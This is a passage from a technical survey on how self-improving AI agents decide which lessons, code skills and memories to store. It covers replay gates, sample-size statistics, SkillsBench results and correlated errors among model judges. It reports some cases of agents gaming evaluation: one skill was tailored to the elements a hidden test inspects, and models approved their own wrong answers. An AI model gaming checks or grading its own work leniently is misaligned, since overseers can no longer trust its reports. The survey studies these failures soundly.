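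The figures for look-alikes, narrowing and the model judge all come from this one paper, which tested only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, all well behind current models. The broader idea of replaying old tasks before storing a lesson has independent support. *AutoRefine* (Qiu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6-terra and drew lessons from batches of runs. Its replay gate accepts a lesson only if it brings a net improvement on cases linked to the original failures and makes no case worse in a second set of past successes and look-alikes. The full system solved 80.56% of tasks on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, and removing the gate lowered that by 16.11 points. Because the second set combines both kinds of case, the result doesn't show how much the look-alikes contribute.

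Other systems test less. The gate in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) replays at most three past failures and two cases that must not get worse. *UpliftMem* (2026) tries each new memory only on the task it came from, which can reveal that a lesson is useless but not that it is too broad. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) runs no trial before storing a lesson, so it doesn't test whether the lesson works. It checks the entry's format and evidence, and confines the lesson to its original family of tasks unless there is explicit support for wider use. Limiting the scope is sensible, and skipping the trial takes much less computation.

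### What 16 clean cases prove

If a lesson passes 16 look-alikes without a failure, that rules out only failure rates above about 17%, at 95% confidence. A lesson that fails in a share p of such cases passes all 16 with probability (1 − p)^16, assuming the cases are independent, and this equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.17. By the same calculation, passing the two protected cases in the *Self-Healing Harness* gate rules out only failure rates above about 78%.

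To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, the gate needs 59 test cases with no failures, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95^n ≤ 0.05. If the operator allows one failure, the gate needs 93 cases. Showing that the rate is at most 1% takes 299 cases with no failures.

More cases also make the gate reject more good lessons, as long as a single failure is enough for rejection.

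| True failure rate on look-alikes | Chance of passing 16 cases | Chance of passing 59 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 55% |
| 2% | 72% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 5% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 3% | almost 0% |

A lesson that fails 10% of the time passes a 16-case test about once in five attempts. It almost never passes a 59-case test, but that test also rejects a lesson that fails only 2% of the time more often than not. The choice between them depends on whether storing a bad lesson or rejecting a mostly reliable one would do more harm. Sixteen cases may be enough for a lesson about formatting reports, but probably not for one about changing permissions.

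These calculations treat the cases as random draws. Tang and colleagues' gate picks the cases most likely to expose a failure, so a clean result may be more reassuring than the table suggests if the gate finds the right ones. If all 59 cases for the lesson about failing tests were outdated tests, a clean result would not show how the lesson handles a broken safeguard.

The paper proves a guarantee for a stricter gate that compares confidence bounds, rather than measured rates, with the limits. The default number of cases is far too small for this gate. With eight target cases and 95% confidence, the formula subtracts more than 2.4 from the measured gain, which cannot exceed 1, so no lesson could pass.

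Chance also produces false rejections. Suppose the agent solves each look-alike and each previously solved task 90% of the time, and a lesson has no effect. In 9% of cases (0.9 × 0.1), the run without the lesson will succeed and the run with it will fail. The probability that this happens in none of the 32 cases is about 5%, so the gate would reject about 95% of such harmless lessons. Tang and colleagues reduce the problem by using the same random seeds for both runs where the environment allows it. Without that control, the default limits work only on tasks with very stable results.

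Reusing the same test cases for many lessons also means that some useless changes will score well by luck. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this with small Qwen2.5 models that repeatedly edited their own instructions. The usual rule kept any edit that raised the score on the same 40 problems. When one edit was known to be useful, 30–42% of the changes it kept brought no real improvement. When no large improvement was available, it kept 13 to 21 useless changes per run.

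The proposed remedy is a test that requires stronger evidence before the agent accepts a change. The test starts with a score of 1 and ignores cases where the old and new versions both succeed or both fail. It multiplies the score by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds and by 0.5 whenever only the old one does. The agent adopts the change if the score reaches 20 and rejects it if the cases run out first. If a change brings no improvement, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the test checks it.

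Reaching 20 takes at least eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one loss. A lesson tested on eight target cases would therefore have to turn all eight from failures into successes. The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so an agent that proposes 100 useless changes could still adopt about five. In the experiment with one useful edit, the test kept only that edit. ZayxShawn tried the test only on instruction edits, not stored lessons, and only with models of at most three billion parameters.

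## Accepting code skills that an agent has written

A lesson has to be tested through the agent that reads it, but anyone can run a code skill directly, which makes outright faults easy to find. A skill that runs may still not belong in the library. For example, an upload script with an unnecessary `--legacy` flag may run without an error, and it will then be accepted if the only test is whether it runs.

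### Voyager's check

The best-known early check on agent-written skills is in Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues built in 2023. GPT-4 wrote a short program for a task such as crafting a tool, and Voyager ran it in the game. GPT-4 then revised the code using error messages and feedback from the game, such as a message that the player lacked an ingredient. In a separate call, GPT-4 judged from the player's state whether the task was complete. If it was, Voyager stored the program with a description and retrieved it later for similar tasks.

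Success is fairly easy to judge in Minecraft, since an item is either in the inventory or not. But Voyager accepted a program after a single success, in the same situation in which the model had written and debugged it. It didn't first check whether the program worked elsewhere, or whether the agent would have done just as well without it.

### From working script to stored skill

An operator today can do more checks before accepting a skill. The first is to run the skill in a new agent session and a new container (an isolated system with no files left over from the author's work). This can reveal hidden dependencies, such as an upload script that works only because its author had already logged in to the server. The operator should also check the log to confirm that the new session found and used the skill.

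The next check is to test the skill on inputs that its author did not see. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 87 professional tasks with automatic pass/fail tests, gives an example of what happens without this check. An agent wrote a skill for fixing an unstable web page while working inside the environment where the task would be graded. The skill named that page's faulty components and listed the elements that the hidden test would inspect, so it was useless for any other page. New sessions with this skill always passed, whereas sessions with the human-written skill always failed.

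The operator then runs the same inputs several times with the skill and several times without it. Even good skills can fail this comparison. The human-written skills in SkillsBench raised scores on average but lowered them by 7.4 points on an exam-scheduling task, apparently because the agent followed a generic recipe instead of a better approach it would have found by itself.

This comparison tests the skill as a whole. If the upload script also confirms that the file arrived, a step the agent tends to forget, the script will do better than no skill and will be accepted with its unnecessary flag. Showing that the flag is unnecessary requires comparing the script with and without it.

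The fourth step is to load the skill together with the existing library and rerun tasks that the library already handles, because a new skill with a vague description may be selected for the wrong tasks, or its instructions may conflict with another skill's. The operator should admit the skill only after it passes this step, in exactly the version that passed, and should treat an edited script as a new candidate.

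### Self-written skills without a gate

SkillsBench shows how agents perform when the skills they write go straight into use. In one session, an agent received a task description and Anthropic's guide to writing skills, and was told to write a skill but not solve the task. In a second session, the agent attempted the task with only the finished skill. Li and colleagues tested three commercial coding agents this way and planned three attempts at each task.

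| Agent and model | No skills (%) | Self-written skills (%) | Human-curated skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8.

A version of the paper from February 2026 reported a loss of only 1.3 points. In that version, the agent wrote down the relevant procedures and then solved the task in the same session. Whatever it had worked out while writing was still in its context, so the written skill probably made little difference. The 1.3 points were an average over five older configurations, whose results ranged from a loss of 5.6 points for GPT-5.2 to a gain of 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newer experiment is closer to how a library works, because a later session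 has only the stored skill. The models and some of the tasks also changed, so the new procedure may not explain the whole difference.

Bad skills may not fully explain the drop below the no-skill score. Li and colleagues read the logs of runs chosen for their extreme results, and 10 of the 12 from Codex and Gemini CLI contained no sign that the agent had opened the skills. An unopened skill can't help and is unlikely to do harm, so these runs don't explain the drop. In one Claude Code task, where both sessions shared a container, writing the skill used up the run before the solver had produced anything.

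Some skills misled the agent. One contained a script for measuring vital signs from radar data, with plausibility limits too loose to catch the script's implausible output. Another gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent applied its conversion without questioning it, producing a mass that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the verifier that decides whether to admit a skill may also need correcting.

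### Tests from a separate session

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) added a tester to this process. One model session, the author, writes a skill and runs it. Another session, the tester, writes tests for the output. The tester sees the task, its inputs and the output, but not the skill's code or the author's reasoning. If a test fails, the tester explains the likely cause and the author revises the skill, up to 15 times in all. Once every test passes, the system runs the skill in a fresh environment against the benchmark's hidden tests. The author and tester learn only whether it passed. If it failed, the tester writes harder tests and the loop continues, for up to five rounds of hidden tests.

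The table shows pass rates on 85 SkillsBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The two middle rows each come from a single run.

| Condition | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No skill | 30.6 |
| Background documents only, no skill | 42.4 |
| Skill revised using only hidden pass/fail results | 41.1 |
| Complete system | 71.1 |
| Human-curated skills | 53.5 |

About 12 points of the gain could have come from the background documents alone. Adding only pass/fail results didn't increase that, presumably because a bare failure doesn't show what to fix. The rest of the gain seems to have come from the tester's explanations.

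But the complete system could consult the hidden tests up to five times, on the same tasks that determined its final score. No ablation kept the tester but removed this access. The 71.1% therefore applies to skills developed with a reliable outside verifier, which many operators don't have. Skills made by Opus 4.6 also raised the scores of six other models by 35 to 44 points, so they weren't tied to one model, but this was measured on the same tasks.

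A single pass can also overstate how well a skill works. For 75 of the 85 tasks (88%), a skill passed the hidden tests at some point during development, but the average pass rate in the final evaluation was 17 percentage points lower.

A case from Zhang and colleagues shows why the hidden tests mattered. The task was to find a planet's orbital period from measurements of a star's brightness. The skill's output passed all 15 of the tester's checks but failed one of the four hidden tests. The tester had accepted any period within 1% of its own estimate, but the hidden test required five correct decimal places. Later the tester made the opposite mistake and rejected the skill's answer of 3.24156 days because its own cruder method had given a less accurate 3.24158. Separating the tester from the author prevents them from sharing the same reasoning, but the tester can still get the answer wrong.

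### Tests built from outside sources

In *OPENSKILL*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) did not use the hidden tests at all during development. Their system searches documentation, code repositories and the web for material to put in a skill. A separate search looks for facts to test the skill against, such as the known number of rows in a public dataset or a published result for a standard input. An isolated session turns these facts into tests, and the system revises the skill for up to three rounds. With Claude Opus 4.6, the pass rate on SkillsBench was 43.6%, compared with 25.5% without skills and 44.5% with human-curated ones. GPT-5.2 improved from 25.0% to 42.1%.

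These are large gains for a system that never sees the hidden tests, but its own tests only weakly predicted the hidden results. Yan and colleagues examined 84 skill sets. Of the 58 that passed the system's tests, 25 failed the hidden ones. Of the 26 that failed the system's tests, eight would have passed the hidden ones. The success rate on the hidden tests was thus only 57% for skill sets that passed the system's tests and 31% for those that failed, compared with 49% overall.

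Of the 25 false acceptances, 12 passed most but not all of the hidden tests. In another 11, the output often had the right form but the wrong content, such as a valid data file with incorrect numbers. The other two were entirely wrong. Five of the eight false rejections happened because the test system broke down, mostly on unusual jobs such as security patches.

A list of what the tests cover would not have revealed this. In a sample of 15 tasks, a model judged that the system's tests addressed 88.9% of the purposes behind the hidden tests. But a test can address the purpose "check the total" by confirming only that the total is positive. Similarly, a test of the upload script might check only that a file with the right name exists on the server, so an empty file would pass. Comparing the file's contents with the original would catch that.

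The authors also took the system apart on SocialMaze, a set of social reasoning tasks.

| Condition, Claude Opus 4.6 | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No skill | 81.6 |
| Skills without outside sources or tests | 74.5 |
| Skills with outside sources only | 80.6 |
| Skills with tests only | 80.8 |
| Skills with both | 82.7 |

Each component recovered about six points, but only the full system did better than having no skill, and only by 1.1 points. The safeguards here mostly undid damage that the skills had caused. Allowing more rounds of revision lowered the score, to 79.9% with five rounds and 78.0% with ten, probably because the skill's author was fitting it to the tests rather than to the task.

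Creating the skills for one SkillsBench task took about 749,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 39 minutes. That much work is reasonable for a procedure an agent will use every week, but hard to justify for one it may never need again.

### When the author writes the tests

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler arrangement. The same process that writes a skill may also write tests for its code. If it does, the system adds the skill to the library only after the code passes, and sends failures back for repair. For written instructions, or code without tests, the system relies on trial execution and feedback from the run that led to the skill.

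When an agent writes both a skill and its test, the same misunderstanding can affect both. An agent that believes uploads need `--legacy` may write a test that checks whether the command contains `--legacy`. The script then passes whether or not the flag is needed, much as wrong programs passed the tests that Reflexion wrote for itself.

Lin and colleagues nonetheless found a net benefit. On 75 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-5.5, their agent scored 46.95% without skills, 53.42% with its own skills and 59.67% with human-written ones. These comparisons are of whole systems and don't show how much the tests contributed. Codex and Claude Code, on the same model, also gained slightly from their own skills (2.7 and 1.8 points). The agents in this study wrote their skills after attempting the task, rather than before, and only where they had a usable run to learn from, which may explain why they gained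 when SkillsBench reported losses.

The agent produced usable skills for 47 of the 75 tasks, and the other 28 counted as zero. On the 47, its score rose from 74.92% to 85.24%, above the 81.17% it reached with human-written skills. The averages imply that it scored essentially zero on the other 28 without skills. Its own skills made it more reliable at tasks it could already do at least some of the time, but with human-written skills it also scored roughly 24% on the other 28. The experiment tested each skill on the task it came from, so it doesn't show how well the skills work on unfamiliar inputs.

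An operator who compares only pass rates would miss that a skill can be worth keeping because it saves time. On the 47 tasks, the median run took 435 seconds with the agent's own skills and 729 seconds without any.

### Judging the library as a whole

The remaining danger is that a skill can pass its own test but cause problems when used with other skills. Suppose one skill uploads programs and another restarts the server whenever its settings change. Both pass their tests, but an agent that uses them on the same job may restart the server halfway through an upload.

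*When Skills Fail to Compose* examines failures that occur when skills are combined, but its skills were trained into a model's weights, so it is only indirect evidence about skills stored as text or code. In SkillsBench, which tested stored skills, curated skills raised pass rates by 18 to 19 points on tasks that came with one to three of them, but by 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. Conflicting instructions could explain the difference, but so could the tasks themselves, since the benchmark didn't vary the number of skills on the same task.

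*SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests the skill library as a whole instead of each skill separately. An agent works through a set of training tasks, and a model proposes additions, edits and deletions based on the results. The agent then attempts a separate set of selection tasks with the changed library, and the system keeps the changes only if the average score on those tasks improves. The final evaluation uses a third set of tasks that plays no part in these decisions.

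On SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet-editing tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.3% without skills and 56.5% with the complete system. When Hu and colleagues removed the gate, the score dropped to 42.5%, so an unchecked skill library was slightly worse than none. Removing the system's slower, less frequent updates, along with the general skills they produce, lowered the score almost as much, to 42.7%.

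Testing the whole library can catch conflicts that a test of each skill would miss, if the selection tasks use the conflicting skills together. It is worse at showing which changes helped. One update may contain up to five new skills and three edits, so a useless skill can be accepted along with a useful one. The rule may also be less strict in practice than it sounds. In one run with a small Qwen model, the library grew from five skills to ten while accuracy on the selection set stayed at 17.5%. The gate may have accepted the change because its score can include partial credit.

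Reusing one selection set also lets some changes into the library by luck, as in ZayxShawn's experiment. The third set of tasks protects the published result from this overfitting, but it doesn't keep the lucky changes out. An operator can reduce the problem by regularly replacing some selection tasks and by repeating the comparison before accepting a small gain.

An operator also cannot test every combination of skills. SELM's library holds up to 30 skills and gives the agent three per task, so a new skill added to 29 others could appear in 406 different sets of three. It makes more sense to run the agent's normal retrieval on a sample of real tasks, see which skills it loads together, and test those combinations.

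## When the model that wrote a lesson also approves it

Testing a lesson properly can take dozens of runs, so an operator may ask a model for its opinion instead. Suppose the deployment agent writes "uploads need the --legacy flag", and the operator has the same model review the lesson in five new sessions. Each session reads the log of the original run and approves the lesson. All five approvals rest on one model and the same two upload attempts.

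### What five approvals are worth

Survey statisticians have long used a formula for this situation, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to panels of language models. If the errors of n checks have an average pairwise correlation of r, the checks carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent checks. The correlation is 0 if one check's mistakes are unrelated to another's, and 1 if all checks fail on the same cases. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n, but averaging correlated errors only multiplies it by (1 + (n − 1) × r)/n. The formula gives the number of independent checks that would reduce the variance by the same amount.

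Five checks whose errors correlate at r = 0.8 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent checks. Adding more checks hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, or 1.25 here.

Many gates require every reviewer to approve a lesson. If two reviewers each approve a share p of bad lessons, and their mistakes on bad lessons correlate at r, the share they both approve is p² + r × p × (1 − p). With p at 20%, two independent reviewers would let through 4% of bad lessons. With a correlation of 0.8, they would let through 16.8%, so the second reviewer adds little.

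A correlation of 0.8 is realistic for one model voting repeatedly. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models judge several times which of two answers was better, with settings that let the verdict vary between tries. On one benchmark, the errors correlated at 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula, five votes from a Qwen3 model count as less than 1.1 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax model count as about 1.3 to 1.4.

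### Different models, similar mistakes

Having a different model approve the lesson helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

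In Kohli's panel, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Human annotators disagreed about many of the items, so some of these errors are debatable, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

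Some of Kohli's models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer ones on pairs of answers where the better one was known. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated with one another more strongly than weaker models' errors did. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, measured 21 judge configurations, some using models from the same family.

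| Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five small open-weight models (same study) | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Six frontier models and those five (same study) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The last column doesn't predict accuracy. The 11-model panel has the most independent information, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. The SynthAVE panel beat each of its members, while Kohli's panel did no better, or only negligibly better, than its best member.

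*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes another case that the formula misses. The experimenters replaced one of seven model judges with a verification signal. The panel became more accurate, although its effective number of votes didn't measurably change. The gain came entirely from close votes, because changing one vote can't change the outcome when at least five of the seven judges agree. An operator with a reliable check should therefore let it veto a lesson instead of counting it as one vote.

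### A preference for familiar text

Models also tend to favour their own writing. This is hard to measure, because a model's own answers may be better than the alternatives. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied a related bias, where a judge favours answers from another model in its own family. They had four families of open-weight models judge one another's answers. They then compared how often a Qwen judge, for example, chose Qwen's answers with how often the other judges chose the same answers. All four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

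Familiarity may explain much of this bias. Answers from a judge's own model family were more predictable to it, and adjusting for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%. A model's own wording should be the most familiar to it, so a model reviewing its own lesson may be at least as biased, although this experiment excluded that case. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

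Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. Models less accurate than the one that produced the key scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. The error was often largest for models from the same company.

### How inflated grades build up in memory

When an agent stores its own grades, mistakes in those grades affect later tasks. Asadolahi and colleagues first measured how often models approved their own wrong answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. The correct answers weren't all established in the same way, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

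If an agent retrieves its highest-graded memories, inflated grades make it retrieve overrated ones too often. If it retrieves by similarity alone, as the database-query agent did, it still sees the grade beside each memory and may trust a wrong example because of it. The database-query agent made errors on 32% of questions when it retrieved no wrong memories with passing grades, and on 61% when all the memories it retrieved were wrong but had passing grades. The pattern held among easy, medium and hard questions. But the agent failed on 47.6% of questions without any memory, so part of the difference may arise because easier questions within each difficulty group retrieve fewer of these wrong memories.

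These extra errors produce more bad memories, which the agent again grades. Let p be the share of approved memories that are wrong. Asadolahi and colleagues estimated the agent's error rate as e = 0.32 + 0.38p. The grader approved 76% of wrong queries and 90% of correct ones, so the share of newly approved memories that are wrong is

0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90 × (1 − e)).

If bad memories had no effect on the agent, e would stay at 0.32 and 28% of approved memories would be wrong. Putting that 28% back into the equation for e raises the share to about 39%, and repeating the step brings it to a stable 45%. The measured share was 42%, about one and a half times what a single round of lenient grading would cause, but it levelled off. In the same model, an agent that relied more heavily on its memories could end up with a store in which every approved entry is wrong.

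### What a second grader can repair

A second grader can correct inflated grades only if it tracks the truth and doesn't repeat the first grader's mistakes. Suppose a correction moves each stored grade part of the way towards the second grader's. Let B be the variance of the inflation across memories, β the degree to which the second grader's errors follow that inflation, and N the variance of its remaining errors. The best such correction removes this share of B:

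(1 − β)² × B / ((1 − β)² × B + N).

If N equals B, a second grader whose errors are unrelated to the inflation (β = 0) can remove half of the inflation. At β = 0.5 it can remove a fifth, and at β = 1 it can't remove any. Rescaling all the grades by the same rule doesn't help, because if a right and a wrong memory have the same grade, their grades would still match afterwards.

Asadolahi and colleagues tested several options for a second grader on 300 factual memories written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Before correction, the stored grades had a correlation of 0.22 with correctness. The last column shows how much each grader changed that correlation.

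| Second grader | Correlation with correctness | Correlation of its errors with the inflation | Change in accuracy of stored grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering again several times | 0.10 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Same model, told to look for faults | 0.22 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | +0.10 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.05 |
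| A check against retrieved documents | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.59 |

This was an unusually hard set for a model to grade from what it already knew. Haiku had approved 144 of its answers, and only 15 of those were right. When all three GPT-5.4 models agreed, they were right 21% of the time. A second model would probably do better at reviewing a lesson it can check by reasoning.

The correction that improved the database agent's results used no second model. It lowered a memory's grade if the stored query failed, timed out or gave different results when run twice. It also lowered the grade if the query returned nothing when the question called for an answer, or if it searched for a name that wasn't in the question, a sign that the agent had copied the name from another memory. These checks missed many wrong memories, but 90% of the 649 they flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all memories.

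That precision matters more than catching every error. If demoting a wrong memory brings a gain g and demoting a good one causes a loss h, the correction helps when the share of flagged memories that are wrong exceeds h/(g + h). When g and h are equal, the threshold is 50%. Across two runs with different question orders, the correction raised accuracy by 1.9 and 3.9 points over self-graded memory, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The correction needed no extra model calls.

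### How far one model can get alone

A model can still learn something from its own judgements. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained models on solutions the models had written and graded themselves, using puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. This training changes the model's weights, so it is only indirect evidence about memory. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round and to 44.8% with the best self-grading procedure, compared with 53.3% when solutions were graded against the true answers. Further rounds of self-grading added little, but following the self-graded rounds with one that used the true answers raised accuracy to 53.2%.

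The 12-billion-parameter version came much closer, reaching 52.8% after several rounds of criticism and revision, against 53.6% with true answers. Proposed solutions to these puzzles are easy to check, as with the satisfiability puzzles on which newer models corrected themselves well. Qi and colleagues also obtained more accurate grades by having a model grade each solution repeatedly and keeping only the solutions on which most of its verdicts agreed. Repeated grading can show where a model is unsure, but it can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

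Agreement over time can be misleading too. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite a running summary after each step. Each version builds on the previous one, so a claim can survive ten rewrites without any new support. In the one run they traced claim by claim, an error persisted despite observations that should have corrected it.

### Checking a memory against its source

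A model's approval is more informative when the model can compare the memory with a source text. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, propose such a check for facts that an agent extracts from conversations, documents or tool outputs. Before storing a fact, the gate prompts the model five times to rate how strongly the source supports it, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). It stores the fact if the average is at least 0.7. If the source gives Alice's graduation year as 2012, "Alice graduated in 2015" should score close to 0.

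Zhang and Li tested the gate on equal numbers of correct and altered facts, so half of the stored facts would be wrong without the gate. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Source | Wrong facts among those stored (%) | Correct facts stored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short synthetic texts | 1.2 | 100 |
| Long conversations (LoCoMo) | 34.1 | 58 |
| Conversations with personal details (MSC) | 36.7 | 93 |

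The result on synthetic texts is close to a best case, because the facts came from only five short sources and some of the false ones had an obvious contradiction added at the end. In the long conversations, the gate rejected 42% of the correct facts because it required explicit support, and the evidence was often implied or spread over many turns.

The middle column also makes the gate look stricter than it was. The LoCoMo test had 50 correct and 50 false facts, and the percentages imply that the gate stored 29 of the correct ones and 15 of the false ones. The MSC test had 41 of each, and the gate stored 38 correct facts and 22 false ones, more than half of the false facts. Using a stronger model, Llama-3.3-70B, lowered the share of wrong facts to 19.0% on LoCoMo and 32.1% on MSC.

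Scoring each fact repeatedly helped little here, as the formula would suggest. With a variable threshold on the synthetic texts, going from one score to ten reduced Qwen's share of wrong facts from 6.9% to 5.6%, and Llama's stayed at 0.2%. Raising a fixed threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut Qwen's share much more, from 6.9% to 1.2%. Five scores took about a third of a second per fact, and a single score took less than a tenth.

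The gate checks whether the source supports a memory, but it can't check whether the source is right. If Alice gives the wrong year or a manual is out of date, the mistake can pass with a perfect score. In the upload example, the log fully supports "an upload succeeded with --legacy" but not "uploads need the --legacy flag". A strict reviewer should reject the second claim, but might accept it if the help text recommends the flag for connection problems.

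### Ways to make the second check more independent

Switching to another model family is the easiest change. In SynthAVE, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. If the same correlations applied to two reviewers who each approve 20% of bad lessons, both would approve 12.5% of bad lessons if they came from the same family and 9.4% if they came from different ones. But choosing a model from another company may not reduce the correlation. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and at 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Pairing a frontier model with a small open-weight one lowered the figure to 0.07, but the small models chose the right answer only about two thirds of the time, so as reviewers they might reject many good lessons.

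Another option is to hide the author's reasoning from the reviewer. The tester in CoEvoSkills worked this way, but that study didn't measure what the separation alone contributed. Asadolahi and colleagues' results suggest a limit to this approach. When the same model answered again several times, the resulting check's errors were almost unrelated to the original inflation, but the check was also barely related to the truth. A new session given the upload log without the lesson might propose a network fault, but it couldn't tell whether that or the lesson's explanation is right.

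Giving the reviewer different evidence has a much larger effect. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) asked three small models to judge factual claims, some with an altered number or name. Without references, all three accepted the same false claim about 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent when a number was altered, and 18 times as often when a name was altered. When the same models received a trusted reference with each claim, they never unanimously accepted a false one. This is the best case, because the references were reliable and relevant. With references found by a keyword search, the panel still accepted fewer false claims than it did without references, but it also rejected more true ones.

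Executable checks produce evidence that no reviewer had before, which may be why Tang and colleagues' gate worked less well when a model's judgement replaced the checks. For the upload lesson, one successful upload without the flag would outweigh all five approvals. A model reviewer can still help by suggesting that test, which only requires it to come up with another explanation, not to determine which one is true.

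## Tasks with no cheap way to check success

Most of the checks so far depend on something that shows whether the agent succeeded, such as a test suite, a database or the uploaded file. Suppose an agent negotiates with a company's suppliers and, after one seemingly good deal, writes the lesson "mention a rival's quote in the first message". The company may not know whether the deal was good until the order arrives months later. An experienced buyer could judge it sooner, but only by reading the whole exchange, and two buyers might disagree about whether a 3% discount was worth annoying the supplier.

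In research, advice, writing and long projects, success is delayed, takes a lot of work to judge, or is open to dispute, and often more than one of these is true. The operator still has several options, but they all give weaker evidence than a good test.

### Checking part of the claim

Many lessons contain a claim that can be checked. For example, an agent's emails with a supplier can show that the agent mentioned a rival's quote and that the supplier then lowered its price by 3%, but not that the quote caused the discount or would work on other suppliers. The agent can store the confirmed part as an event and leave out the rest.

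*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) describes SelfSuite, a system that uses partial checks. After each attempt at a task, SelfSuite looks up the affected records and gives the results to model judges along with the transcript, so the judges can compare what the agent wrote with what it changed. All the judges in the reported experiments had these results, so the lookups' contribution is unknown.

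The results of a task that are easy to check may not be the important ones. For example, when an agent negotiates with a supplier, the records show the price but not the supplier's goodwill, so an agent that keeps only confirmed claims will mostly store lessons about getting lower prices.

### A model judge with written criteria

For the rest of the claim, the operator can write down what counts as success and have a model score the agent's work against it. In SelfSuite, the agent's own model writes the criteria before deployment. It reads the job's rules, the tool descriptions and three sample tasks, then writes fixed instructions for one to three judges. One judge might check the outcome and another whether the agent followed company policy. If the judges fail an attempt, the agent tries once more with feedback based on their reasons. The system keeps the first attempt unless the second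 passes or scores much higher.

Asgari and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5 on simulated customer-service tasks and on AppWorld, hiding the correct outcomes from the system. The system succeeded on 82.4% of tasks, versus 76.4% for the plain agent, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.3 to 12.3 points. In a second experiment the gain was 7.8 points, and removing the second attempt eliminated it. Removing memory lowered the success rate by 6.4 points on average but raised it in two of the five repeats. The judges were useful for choosing between two attempts, but the experiment doesn't show that they can identify which lessons are reliable. A simulation also allows a second attempt from the same starting point, which isn't possible with a real supplier.

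The judges were also strict. In one run on airline tasks, they passed 6% of the agent's work, although 66% of it was correct. If judges like these decided which lessons an agent stores, they would reject most of the good lessons along with most of the bad ones.

### Why self-judgment was enough in EATS

*EATS* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its agent answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays using six specialised tools. After each case, the model scores every tool call on five written criteria, such as whether the output was relevant and whether it added information. The agent receives these scores when a similar question comes up. Qwen3-VL 32B answered 64.0% of the questions correctly without this memory and 65.2% with it. Accuracy was 65.1% when the scorer was given the correct answers.

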